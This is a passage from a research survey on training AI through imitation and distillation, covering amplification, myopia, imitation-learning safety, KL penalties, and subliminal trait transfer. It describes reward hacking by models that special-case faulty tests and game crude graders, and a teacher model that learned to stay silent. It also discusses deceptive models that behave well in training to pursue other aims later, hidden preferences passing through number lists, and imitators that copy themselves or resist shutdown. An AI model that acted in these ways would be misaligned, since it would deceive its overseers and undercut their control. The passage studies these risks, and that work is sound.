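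Training on ratings one step at a time doesn't help if the ratings leave out an important later consequence. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. A judge model rated each turn, and the rating affected only that turn. The trained model kept inspecting footage, and 44.1% of its attempts hit a limit before finishing, compared with 0.3% when training used only the final result. A correct action value would have accounted for the risk of reaching that limit, but the judge's ratings apparently did not. Phasing out the ratings partway through training gave the best overall results.

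### What a longer horizon requires

If a rating already accounts for the future, a one-step loss is the correct way to use it. Lengthening the horizon later changes the agent's aim rather than helping it pursue the same aim with more foresight.

A developer who wants a longer horizon first has to turn the ratings back into rewards. The approval conversion is one way to do this, and it recovers the original rewards if the ratings are exact action values. In the waiting game, a long-run learner trained on these rewards would collect. But the one-step learner already did that, so the longer horizon brings no improvement unless the developer knows more about the true reward.

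With preference data, the learner can estimate reward and anticipated value separately. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, score each clip by its rewards plus the value of the state where it ends, and fit both functions to people's choices. They tested this on a 25-square grid with two simulated people who had the same goal. One wrongly believed that a robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The method recovered the same reward function from both people's choices, so it could separate their goal from their beliefs.

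Learning took about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for 25 squares. It was faster when both clips ended in the same state, because the anticipated value then cancels and only the reward affects the choice. The simulated people followed the assumed choice formula exactly, which real people may not do.

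## Imitating people as a route to safe systems

When an overseer rates an agent's proposed actions, the agent may learn to make them look better than they are. Training a model to imitate a trusted person avoids this, because the person answers each question without seeing the model's answer. The loss measures the distance between the two answers, so making the model's answer more persuasive doesn't reduce the loss unless it also brings the answer closer to the person's.

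A model that copies one person can't do much that the person can't. To get past that limit, Christiano proposed letting the person work with copies of the model and then training the model to imitate what they produce together.

### Amplification and HCH

Suppose someone has to choose a site for a town's new bridge. The question is too big to answer at once, but it splits into smaller ones:

- Should the bridge go at the mill or at the ferry?
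  - What would it cost at each site?
    - How wide is the river at each site?
    - What does a metre of bridge cost?
  - How many people a day would use it at each site?

If the river is 40 metres wide at the mill and 60 at the ferry, and a metre of bridge costs €50,000, a bridge would cost €2 million at the mill and €3 million at the ferry. With 400 daily users at the mill and 900 at the ferry, that is €5,000 and about €3,300 per daily user, so the ferry is the better site.

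*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a person answering a question with access to a model M. Imitative amplification repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M). In the example, M might at first answer only the questions that need no splitting. A person with access to M can then work out the two costs, and M learns to give them directly. In the next round, the person asks M for the costs and the numbers of users, and M learns to choose the site. Each training example pairs one question with one answer, but every round lets M answer questions that need a taller tree.

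The loop resembles expert iteration, with the person in place of the search program. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) note in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* that their method differs in using no external reward. AlphaZero learns from who wins under the rules of chess, whereas here the training signal comes only from combining answers to easier questions. They report that the method efficiently learned complex behaviours in algorithmic tasks, which are very different from choosing a bridge.

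With perfect imitation and unlimited rounds, M would match an idealized arrangement called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, who can each consult further copies, and so on. In symbols, HCH = Amp(HCH).

This equation may have more than one solution, as a commenter on Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) pointed out. If every copy passes the question on unchanged and repeats the reply, any answer satisfies the equation. Building the tree from the bottom avoids the problem if every chain of questions ends with someone who answers without asking another copy.

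Errors are a more practical worry. Suppose every question splits in two, each person has a 1% chance of making a mistake, and any mistake spoils the result. A tree with four levels contains 15 questions and fails 14% of the time, while one with seven levels contains 127 questions and fails 72% of the time. People can catch independent mistakes by cross-checking each other's answers, but this won't reveal a wrong belief about what the town wants if all the copies share it.

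### Imitating now or imitating later

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argues that the model should care only about matching the current answer. Suppose a person would give a detailed plan, and the model will later have to imitate that person carrying it out. Giving the detailed plan adds nothing to the loss now, but imitating its execution will add 3. Giving a simple plan adds 1 now and 0.5 later. A model that cares only about the current answer gives the detailed plan. One that wants the lowest total loss gives the simple one, because 1.5 is less than 3. (Full credit for later tokens created the same incentive in on-policy distillation, where the student learned to avoid openings that were hard to continue.)

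Hubinger is more concerned about deception, in which a model might imitate well during training only so that it can pursue another aim afterwards. A model that places no value on later gains has no reason to do this, since it means giving something up now for a gain that comes later.

A discount factor of zero removes the reward for such trades, but it doesn't determine the model's objective. On a fixed list of questions, a model that tries to minimize total loss gives the same answers as one that tries to minimize only its current loss. The two differ only once their answers influence what comes next. This is one reason to inspect the model as well as its loss. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* pairs imitative amplification with such oversight by having Amp(M) examine M whenever the training target changes.

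### Acting for later without caring about later

Even an agent that cares only about the present may act as if it cared about the future. *Open Problems in Myopia* (Hubinger and a co-author, 2021) illustrates this with a button that, when pressed, earns the agent 1 point in this episode but loses it 10 in the next. A short-sighted agent should press it. An agent that refrains is giving up reward now for reward later, as a deceptive model would.

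They describe several ways in which a short-sighted agent might refrain:

- It may reason that its predecessor thinks the way it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, which leaves it with 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained, and it gets 0.
- It may not know when it is. Suppose pressing costs 10 points to every agent after step 1,000. An agent that puts more than a 10% chance on being past that step expects to lose by pressing. A model that can't tell training from deployment is in a similar position.
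- It may suspect that an earlier agent is simulating it to decide whether to let it exist. It might then pay a cost that benefits the earlier agent, although nothing it does now can change the past.
- Its goal may simply be to leave the button alone. Some short-sighted goal fits any sequence of actions whatsoever, so knowing that an agent is short-sighted never guarantees that it is safe.

The paper considers the last case unlikely to matter in practice. For the others, it suggests a deliberately "dumb" decision theory, under which an agent always defects against its copies and never doubts who it is or what time it is. Causal decision theory, which counts only the effects an action causes, has most of these properties. But an agent that follows it does worse in such situations than agents that follow other theories, so it has a reason to rewrite itself.

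Short-sightedness also doesn't prevent honest mistakes. In the paper's example, an imitator sees a person buy paperclips, concludes that people try to acquire paperclips, and starts turning the universe into paperclips.

### Learners that shape their own data

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, ran experiments on a game much like the button. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

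| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step and 1 less at the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. With a discount factor of zero, a standard policy-gradient method learned to defect, as it should.

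The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Many learners now cooperated, especially in large populations with short intervals. Each learner's own updates still didn't account for the future, but learners that had cooperated tended to have higher rewards at the time of comparison, so the outer loop copied them.

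A longer horizon in the outer loop can't fully explain the cooperation, because it appeared even when the loop acted after every step. The learner's current policy is also evidence about its previous action. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step, so its payoff tends to come from the better row of the table.

The same correlation biased Q-learning, which estimates action values, even without an outer loop. The agent repeated its preferred action most of the time and couldn't observe its previous one, so its estimates for defecting and cooperating each came mostly from steps that followed the same action. In three of five runs it went on cooperating 80–90% of the time. The effect is like that of reasoning about similar predecessors in the button example, but here biased averages produced it without any reasoning.

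In a second test, the learner had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best prediction was zero for both. Predicting more than 0.5 for the second number made the first one easier to predict next time. Ordinary training kept both predictions near zero, while population-based training often pushed the second above 0.5.

The researchers also simulated a news recommender whose choice of articles changed what users liked and which users stayed. Population-based training made its predictions accurate sooner but also made users' interests drift faster and further. Among recommenders with over 60% accuracy, those trained this way had changed their users more than equally accurate ones trained without it. The simulation assumes that recommendations change people, so it shows only that selection can strengthen such an effect.

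As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited the next one to arrive. This reduced cooperation and high predictions to nearly their original levels, but it didn't work for the recommender.

The same risk arises if an imitator's answers influence the people it learns from. A company might train several versions, each with a loss on single answers, and keep the one with the lowest loss after months of use. That choice would favour a version whose users had become more predictable, even though no single update rewarded making users more predictable.

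### Can a model reproduce a plan without planning?

In a 2021 online discussion of Hubinger's proposal, critics argued that an AI can't do useful work and remain short-sighted. One participant attributed a kind of conservation law to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk: if an AI's plans reliably have specific, far-reaching consequences, something in the system must have reasoned about those consequences. Yudkowsky endorsed the description. For example, a plan that always gets someone to a shop has to change when a road is closed, so whatever wrote the plan must have taken the closure into account.

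On this view, calling the training short-sighted doesn't change what can happen when a model imitates a far-sighted process. The model may fail to copy the far-sighted reasoning and lose what made the process useful, or it may copy the reasoning in full, along with whatever made the process dangerous.

Hubinger agreed that a useful imitator has to understand long-term planning, and replied that it can use this understanding to predict what the person would say. To predict a grandmaster's sacrifice, for example, a model may have to work out that the sacrifice leads to checkmate. But it also copies the grandmaster's blind spots, while a model that chooses moves in order to win would not.

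The critics also objected that if the person or process being imitated would deceive someone, a faithful imitator would too. Hubinger accepted this, and answered that developers should imitate something that wouldn't. HCH is a candidate, but developers can't simply run it because it would need an enormous number of people. The safety then comes mainly from the choice of target. Short-sightedness is meant to keep the trained copy from having long-term aims of its own.

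Yudkowsky objected that imitations of a person would be imperfect, and that vast amounts of work by imperfect copies would be fatal. He expected copies good enough to trust to arrive years after someone had built a dangerous AI by easier means. Hubinger considered this a fair objection to straightforward imitative amplification. He also thought that HCH was probably safe but not capable enough, and hoped to replace it with stronger targets that a short-sighted model could still pursue safely.

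Yudkowsky made a related argument in 2023, that a model able to simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply that a planning routine needs a goal, a list of available actions and a model of their effects, and that its output is only a plan. For example, an imitator might work out which emails a person would send to have computers manufactured, but no computers get made unless something sends those emails. The routine would be dangerous only if it planned over the imitator's own actions, which imitating a person's planning doesn't require.

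This reply is convincing for a model that only predicts text nobody acts on. It is weaker for an agent whose outputs go straight to an email account, because the agent also carries out the plans it copies from people.

The critics would have to show that ordinary training tends to give a model far-reaching aims of its own once it can reason about far-reaching consequences. They called this a strong default but offered no experiment. Hubinger would have to show that some target is both safe and capable enough, and that training can find a model that really aims to imitate. Hubinger called the training problem the hardest part, because many other aims would produce the same answers during training. The chess model Maia-2 provides slight evidence that ability and aim can be separated, because it detects threats equally well whether or not it is imitating players who miss them.

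### An imitator that asks when unsure

Formal guarantees for imitation usually assume that the learner can start again, as a kart can after it falls off the track. But an assistant who offends a client may not get another client. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) studies an imitator that never restarts but can ask the person it imitates to take over at any step.

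The imitator keeps a list of candidate models of the person, each with a weight that rises when the model predicts the person's choices well. At each step:

1. Sort the candidates by weight. Keep each one whose weight is at least α times the total weight of itself and all those above it.
2. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining candidates gives it.
3. Use whatever probability is left over to ask the person.

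Suppose the weights are 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and α is 0.1. The third candidate drops out because 0.05 is less than a tenth of the total. Suppose also that the first candidate gives the person a 0.7 probability of choosing an Italian restaurant and 0.3 of choosing a French one, while the second gives 0.5 to each. The imitator then picks Italian with probability 0.5 and French with probability 0.3, and asks the person with the remaining probability of 0.2.

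Let w be the starting weight of the correct model of the person. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the correct model never drops out. As long as it stays in, the imitator never chooses an action by itself with a higher probability than the person would, so it won't do anything by itself that the person would never do.

The imitator also asks less and less often. If θ is its probability of asking at a given step and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

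expected sum of θ³ over all time ≤ |A| (24/w + 12) / α³

In a simulation, the imitator learned from a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. It had about half a million candidate models, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 steps, roughly 12,000 of which involved a request, it asked for help 487 times on average. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

The proven bounds are far looser than this. If all the candidates start with equal weight, the chance of ever losing the correct model is at most about five in a billion, which is very low. But the bound on the sum of θ³ is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, even though the sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768. The paper also proves that events the person is very unlikely to cause remain unlikely under the imitator. With these settings and 1,000 steps, that bound falls below 1 only if the person's chance of causing the event is below about e^(−6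 × 10¹⁸). The theorem is therefore useful for things the person would never do, but of almost no use for something they would do once in a million times.

The list of candidates also has to include a correct model of the person, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit is often unrealistic. Someone has to set α well below w without knowing w. The result about unlikely events requires the world to respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. The full method takes too much computation to run, so any practical version would need approximations that the proofs don't cover.

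### Staying close to an imitator

When developers train an imitator further for reward, they usually add a KL penalty that keeps it close to the original model. They hope that a model close to an imitation of people won't do anything people wouldn't do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this limit is weak.

Part of the problem is that a policy can be close to an imitator without being close to the person being imitated. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain harmful action, but the imitator can't rule it out and gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. A new policy that also takes the action once in 1,000 times has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

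Training for reward makes this worse because it searches for behavior that the imitator has failed to rule out. In a situation unlike anything in its data, a careful imitator has to assign some probability to many hypotheses, especially simple ones. Suppose it assigns a probability of one in a million to the hypothesis that, from now on, the person will do whatever maximizes reward. A policy that always behaves this way has a total divergence from the imitator of at most log(1,000,000), or about 13.8, however long it continues, because almost all of the divergence comes from the initial switch.

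The paper's main theorem makes this precise for an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation and prefers short ones. After any event that has never happened before, some policy earns nearly the highest possible reward while its divergence from the imitator stays within a fixed bound. The bound depends mainly on the length of the programs needed to describe the event and the reward. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and it does so extremely slowly.

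The researchers tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open-weight language model. One copy played a student and another played a teacher. The researchers trained the teacher with reinforcement learning, giving it more reward for more positive replies from the student. They limited the teacher's total divergence from the original model to 10 in some runs and 20 in others.

With a budget of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing back, and the scoring program rated this as neutral, which is half the maximum score. The teacher used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which silence was the predictable continuation. With a budget of 10, the teacher did this only some of the time. GPT-3.5, as judge, rated the original model's teaching above the trained teacher's in 89% of comparisons at a budget of 20 and 85% at a budget of 10.

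A divergence of 10 corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even that share of real teaching conversations consists of a teacher ignoring a student. Longer conversations didn't weaken the effect, so a small average divergence per token gives little reassurance if the total is large. But the silent policy was simple for reasons unrelated to reward, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that reward-maximizing behaviour is itself simple.

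The proposed remedy is to measure a policy's divergence from the imitator that asks when unsure. If the correct model is among those the imitator considers, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would, so a policy close to the imitator is at least as close to the person. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for a large language model.

### How capable an imitator could become

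Cohen and Hutter argue that imitation without reward training is unlikely to cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with such control would accept extinction. A system that gained control and accepted extinction would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, and training strongly penalizes terrible imitations.

Cohen and Hutter also answer several counterarguments. David Krueger suggested in 2019 that "achieve this goal in the best way" might be a simpler explanation of people's actions than "achieve it as a person would", so an imitator would learn to optimize. Cohen and Hutter reply that people's actions are visibly not optimal, and that an advanced imitator would learn this. Their reply is compatible with the Mixtral result, in which behaviour the imitator would rarely produce became common only after reward training selected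 for it.

In response to the worry about deception, they imagine a hidden planner inside the network that allows good imitation during training and waits for deployment. During training, the planner only approves the output of the part that does the imitating. A part that always approved would do just as well, so training should gradually put the planner's parameters to better use. They don't consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

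*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) takes a less reassuring view of imitation, although Michael Cohen co-wrote both papers. A language model learns from the writing of a vast number of people, some of them malicious, and the prompt influences which kind of person it imitates. People also lie and try to preserve themselves, so a good imitation may do the same.

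Bengio and colleagues also think that imitation does not keep a system at human level. A model can draw on more knowledge than any one person has, act faster, and use search programs and other tools. Millions of copies could share information far more quickly than people can by talking. They suggest that an imitator with an ordinary human wish to survive might copy itself, and that this alone could take it beyond human abilities.

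This weakens the argument from history. No person has taken control of humanity, which is good evidence about how one person acts, but a million fast copies could each act like a person and together do what no single person could. The argument also doesn't cover HCH, since there are no records of how such an arrangement behaves. However, Bengio and colleagues describe how imitators could become dangerous without estimating how likely that is, and much of the danger depends on running many copies with access to tools, which developers can restrict.

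Cohen and Hutter recommend that regulators treat imitation learners more leniently than agents trained to plan over the long term. This distinction is hard to apply to today's language models, because developers train them first to imitate and then to earn reward.

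## Traits that students pick up besides the skill

Developers who train one model on another model's text usually filter the text first, keeping the correct answers, as DeepSeek did for R1's students, and removing whatever looks wrong. The student model can still pick up habits that this filtering should have kept out.

### Honest solutions from a prompt that encourages cheating

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems that came with test cases. One test in each problem was wrong, so correct code would fail it. To pass every test, the model had to add a special case for the wrong one, which the researchers counted as a hack. They proceeded in three steps:

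1. They added a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's request) telling the model to pass the tests even if that took special-casing, or it would get no reward. The model then hacked 28% of the time.
2. They sampled ten solutions to each problem and kept only honest ones. A second model looked for hacks, and a manual check caught two or three that it had missed. This left 146 examples.
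3. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the system prompt.

The trained model hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. A control model, trained on honest solutions with the system prompt left in, hacked less often than before.

The filter checked the code, but the student also learned to write the reasoning that came before it. Half of the kept samples mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that a test was wrong. In one, the model noticed that a test gave 20 as the minimum of 10, 20 and 0, considered working around the error, and then wrote correct code. According to the researchers, training on such reasoning made the model think about the tests more, which often leads to hacking.

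Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose that under the encouraging prompt, half of the samples dwell on passing the tests. Half of those end in a hack, and so do 6% of the rest, which gives the observed hack rate of 28%. Removing the hacks leaves a set in which 35% of samples dwell on the tests. Suppose also that without the prompt, only 10% of the model's samples dwell on the tests, which at the same rates gives hacks in about 10% of samples.

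| What the student learns from the kept samples | Hack rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| To dwell on the tests as often as they do | 21% |
| The same, and to hack after such reasoning only 10% of the time | 7% |
| To match them exactly | 0% |

A student that perfectly imitated the filtered data would never hack on these problems. The hack rate rises only if the student learns the reasoning faster than it learns the honest endings, which is plausible with 146 examples.

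This also fits the results when the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same data. GPT-4o hacked more after training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked a lot to begin with, hacked less, perhaps because they already thought about the tests and had more to learn from the honest endings. Every model hacked more after training on data with the prompt removed than after training on data that kept it.

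The researchers tested only this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they don't think the effect explains why frontier models hack today. They also didn't train a model on the code alone, a test that would show whether the reasoning is responsible. In a later comment, Azarbal wrote that the suspicious reasoning probably has some effect, but that the prompt may also have influenced all the text in ways no reader would notice.

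### Preferences that pass through lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this second kind of influence in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated part of the study. They told a model in its system prompt that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any reply that wasn't a properly formatted list and trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the rest. They then asked this student about its favourite animal. They also trained a control student on lists the model wrote without the system prompt.

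With Qwen2.5-7B, students often named the teacher's animal more than the control did, as in the original study. The effect was larger for politicians. After training on lists from a teacher told to love Donald Trump, the student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. A simple classifier could hardly tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

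The effect varied widely. Students trained on lists from teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Preferences also transferred through chess moves, though more weakly than through numbers. Google's Gemma3-4B showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Mistral's Ministral-8B showed almost none. Limiting the lists to single digits made the transfer stronger, even though single digits leave less room for a hidden signal.

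Testing a student only for its teacher's known trait can also miss part of what it learned. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) looked at preferences for 30 cities, 30 animals and 30 colours. It reports that related preferences tended to rise together, and that a related preference often rose more than the preference the teacher had.

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start with the same weights. Suppose the teacher takes one small training step d, which makes it like owls more. On an unrelated input, this changes the teacher's outputs by about J d, where J contains the derivative of each output with respect to each weight. The student then trains to make the same change in its own outputs. With a squared-error loss, its step is proportional to JᵀJ d. The overlap between the two steps is

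d · JᵀJ d = |J d|² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever the input. If d was the direction that increased the liking for owls fastest, then to a first approximation, a small student step can't reduce that liking.

A simple network has two weights, u and v. Its preference for owls is u + v, and its numerical output is u − 2v. The teacher raises both weights by 0.1, which raises its preference for owls by 0.2 and lowers its numerical output by 0.1. A student with the same starting weights, trained only on the numerical output, can match it by lowering u by 0.02 and raising v by 0.04. Gradient descent takes this direction, which also raises the student's preference for owls by 0.02.

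Suppose the student is a different network, with a numerical output of u + 2v. To lower that output by 0.1, training reduces u by 0.02 and v by 0.04, which lowers the student's liking for owls by 0.06. In a real network, the starting weights help determine how each output depends on each weight, so the liking for owls can rise or fall in a student whose starting weights differ from the teacher's.

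The theorem gives a direction but no size, and real training takes many steps. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) followed a small network as it learned to match extra outputs of a teacher that could read handwritten digits. The student ended up recognizing 55% of digits on average, where guessing would give 10%. Many slightly helpful steps were enough to produce this improvement. About 78% of the steps pointed at least slightly toward better digit recognition, but the average alignment was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction.

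The theorem mostly doesn't cover the experiments with animals, because a system prompt doesn't change the teacher's weights. This may be one reason some preferences shifted in the wrong direction.

### How far the effect reaches

Cloud and colleagues found that a model's preferences mostly failed to pass to a student trained on number sequences the model wrote if the student was built on a different base model. Later work has found only weak exceptions. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model told to love cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named cats in 57–80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. The same paper cites evidence that ordinary language carries traits between model families better than numbers do.

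Researchers disagree about whether a shared start is necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is, because the student must share the structures that turned the teacher's preference into particular numbers. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the starting weights, training text, size and architecture, and found that none had to match. This is direct evidence that a shared start isn't necessary, though it comes from base models with no chat training. The large gap between the Qwen and Llama students still suggests that a shared base makes transfer much easier.

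A second dispute concerns the training method. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. One student trained under a ChatGPT system prompt mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, but in 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. A developer who tests a student under one prompt could therefore easily miss a trait that appears under another. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports transfer without LoRA, so calling the effect a LoRA artifact seems too strong.

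Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tested a KL penalty as a remedy on students that learned mathematics from teachers that favored a particular animal. The penalty held the student close to its starting model for the first third of training and then faded out. Averaged over five models, the probability of naming the teacher's animal rose by 3.3 percentage points with ordinary training and 0.85 with the penalty. Mathematics accuracy rose by almost the same amount, 23.0 points with ordinary training and 22.2 with the penalty. Applying a penalty late in training worked less well, as did rewording the prompts. However, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* found that regularization can make the effect stronger, so the details of the penalty probably matter.

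### When harmless cheating spreads

The filters in these experiments removed the bad behaviour, but some of its influence remained. In 2025, Taylor and colleagues studied what a student learns from examples that do contain bad behaviour, but only of a harmless kind. In their dataset, *School of Reward Hacks*, a user asks for a piece of work and mentions a crude way of grading it, such as counting keywords, and the assistant games the grading. Models trained to imitate these answers also misbehaved in ways the examples didn't show.

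How far such habits spread depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes two models trained on examples of exploits and tested on 13 new types. Both found about 35% of the exploits when told to look for them. Without that instruction, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B exploited about 25% of cases, while Qwen 3 32B exploited fewer than 5%. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found that hacking learned through reinforcement learning, rather than imitation, spread inconsistently to broader misbehaviour.

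A few bad examples can also matter later, when the student trains for reward. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight models learned to exploit a flawed reward during ordinary reinforcement learning. Training models first on about 15,600 examples, of which 1.2% (fewer than 200) contained a hack, greatly increased hacking in the reinforcement learning that followed, although Llama-3.1-8B still hardly hacked. Those few examples were apparently enough to get most of the models to try hacks, which the flawed reward then reinforced. A filter that leaves about one bad example in every eighty may therefore be good enough for a student that only imitates, but not for one that will later train on a flawed reward.

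The prompt swap from the perfect-labels experiment can also be used to improve behaviour. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* collects answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on them as if the prompt had permitted it. The student therefore trains on answers that are better behaved than its prompt requires, whereas in the original experiment it trained on reasoning that was worse. The method reduced flattery, special-casing of incorrect tests, and gaming of crude grading, even though the training signal still rewarded all three. It doesn't require anyone to identify the bad answers.

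### What a fresh student leaves behind

Copying can also lose things, which is useful if a model has a dangerous ability. "Unlearning" methods train a model to stop showing an ability, but a little further training usually brings it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, looked into why, using small language models. One had learned both English and Korean. Another, the "oracle", had learned only English. The researchers trained two students to match the oracle's outputs on text in both languages:

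| Student's starting weights | Match with the oracle | Learning Korean afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The bilingual model's | Almost exact | Fast |
| Random | Almost exact | About as slow as the oracle |

Both students had a loss close to zero and behaved almost identically, but one still had most of what it needed to use Korean, a difference their outputs didn't show.

An oracle is rarely available, so Lee and colleagues also used ordinary unlearning to suppress the bilingual model's Korean, then distilled the suppressed model into a network with random weights. This student relearned Korean much more slowly than the suppressed model did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model never trained on Korean. The same approach worked for a model meant to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. It worked less well when the suppressed teacher still solved some multiplication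 and division problems, since the student could copy those answers.

Starting from random weights takes a lot of computation. A less demanding version partly scrambles the suppressed model's weights, then repairs the damage by distillation. More scrambling makes the ability harder to restore but takes more computation to repair. At its strongest, this method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the computation. When it targeted weapons-related knowledge in Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, it made relearning harder but also lowered general-knowledge scores by about 5%. Other methods had a similar trade-off in that test.

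These results fit with subliminal learning. In both, a student that shares weights with an earlier model can have traits that don't appear in its training text, and a student with fresh weights is less likely to have them. But Lee and colleagues removed an ability that their teacher no longer displayed. A habit that does appear in the teacher's text, such as dwelling on test cases, can pass to any student trained on it.

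### Habits and long-term goals

Filtering by outcome or appearance guarantees a student's behavior only if the student matches the filtered data exactly, and only in situations like those in the data. In the perfect-labels experiment, the student didn't match the data exactly. In the number experiments, the student could match every list and still change its answer about animals, because none of the lists involved animals. Better filters would help with the reasoning, which a reader can inspect, but would do little about the lists, which contain nothing for a filter to find.

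The students mostly picked up habits or stated preferences. A model that special-cases tests may simply do so whenever it sees test cases. If it had the goal of getting high scores, it would stop special-casing when that lowered its score, look for other ways to raise it, and accept a low score now if that led to higher ones later. The experiments with single coding problems can't distinguish the habit from the goal, because the model writes one answer and the task ends. Similarly, a student that names owls as its favourite animal hasn't shown that it would give up anything for owls.

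Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) ran the closest test so far in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*. They found that hidden dispositions reached students even after a filter had removed visible signs of them, though much less so when the student had a different base model. One was a subtle bias toward one country's interests, which is closer to an aim than a favourite animal is. But they mainly measured whether students would describe the disposition when asked, and a student can describe an aim without acting on it.

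The theorem applies to any small change in the teacher's weights, including one that gives the teacher a long-term goal, but it doesn't show how much of that change a student will acquire. Testing whether a student acquires such a goal would need tasks with several steps, in which the student could give up something early to reach that goal later.
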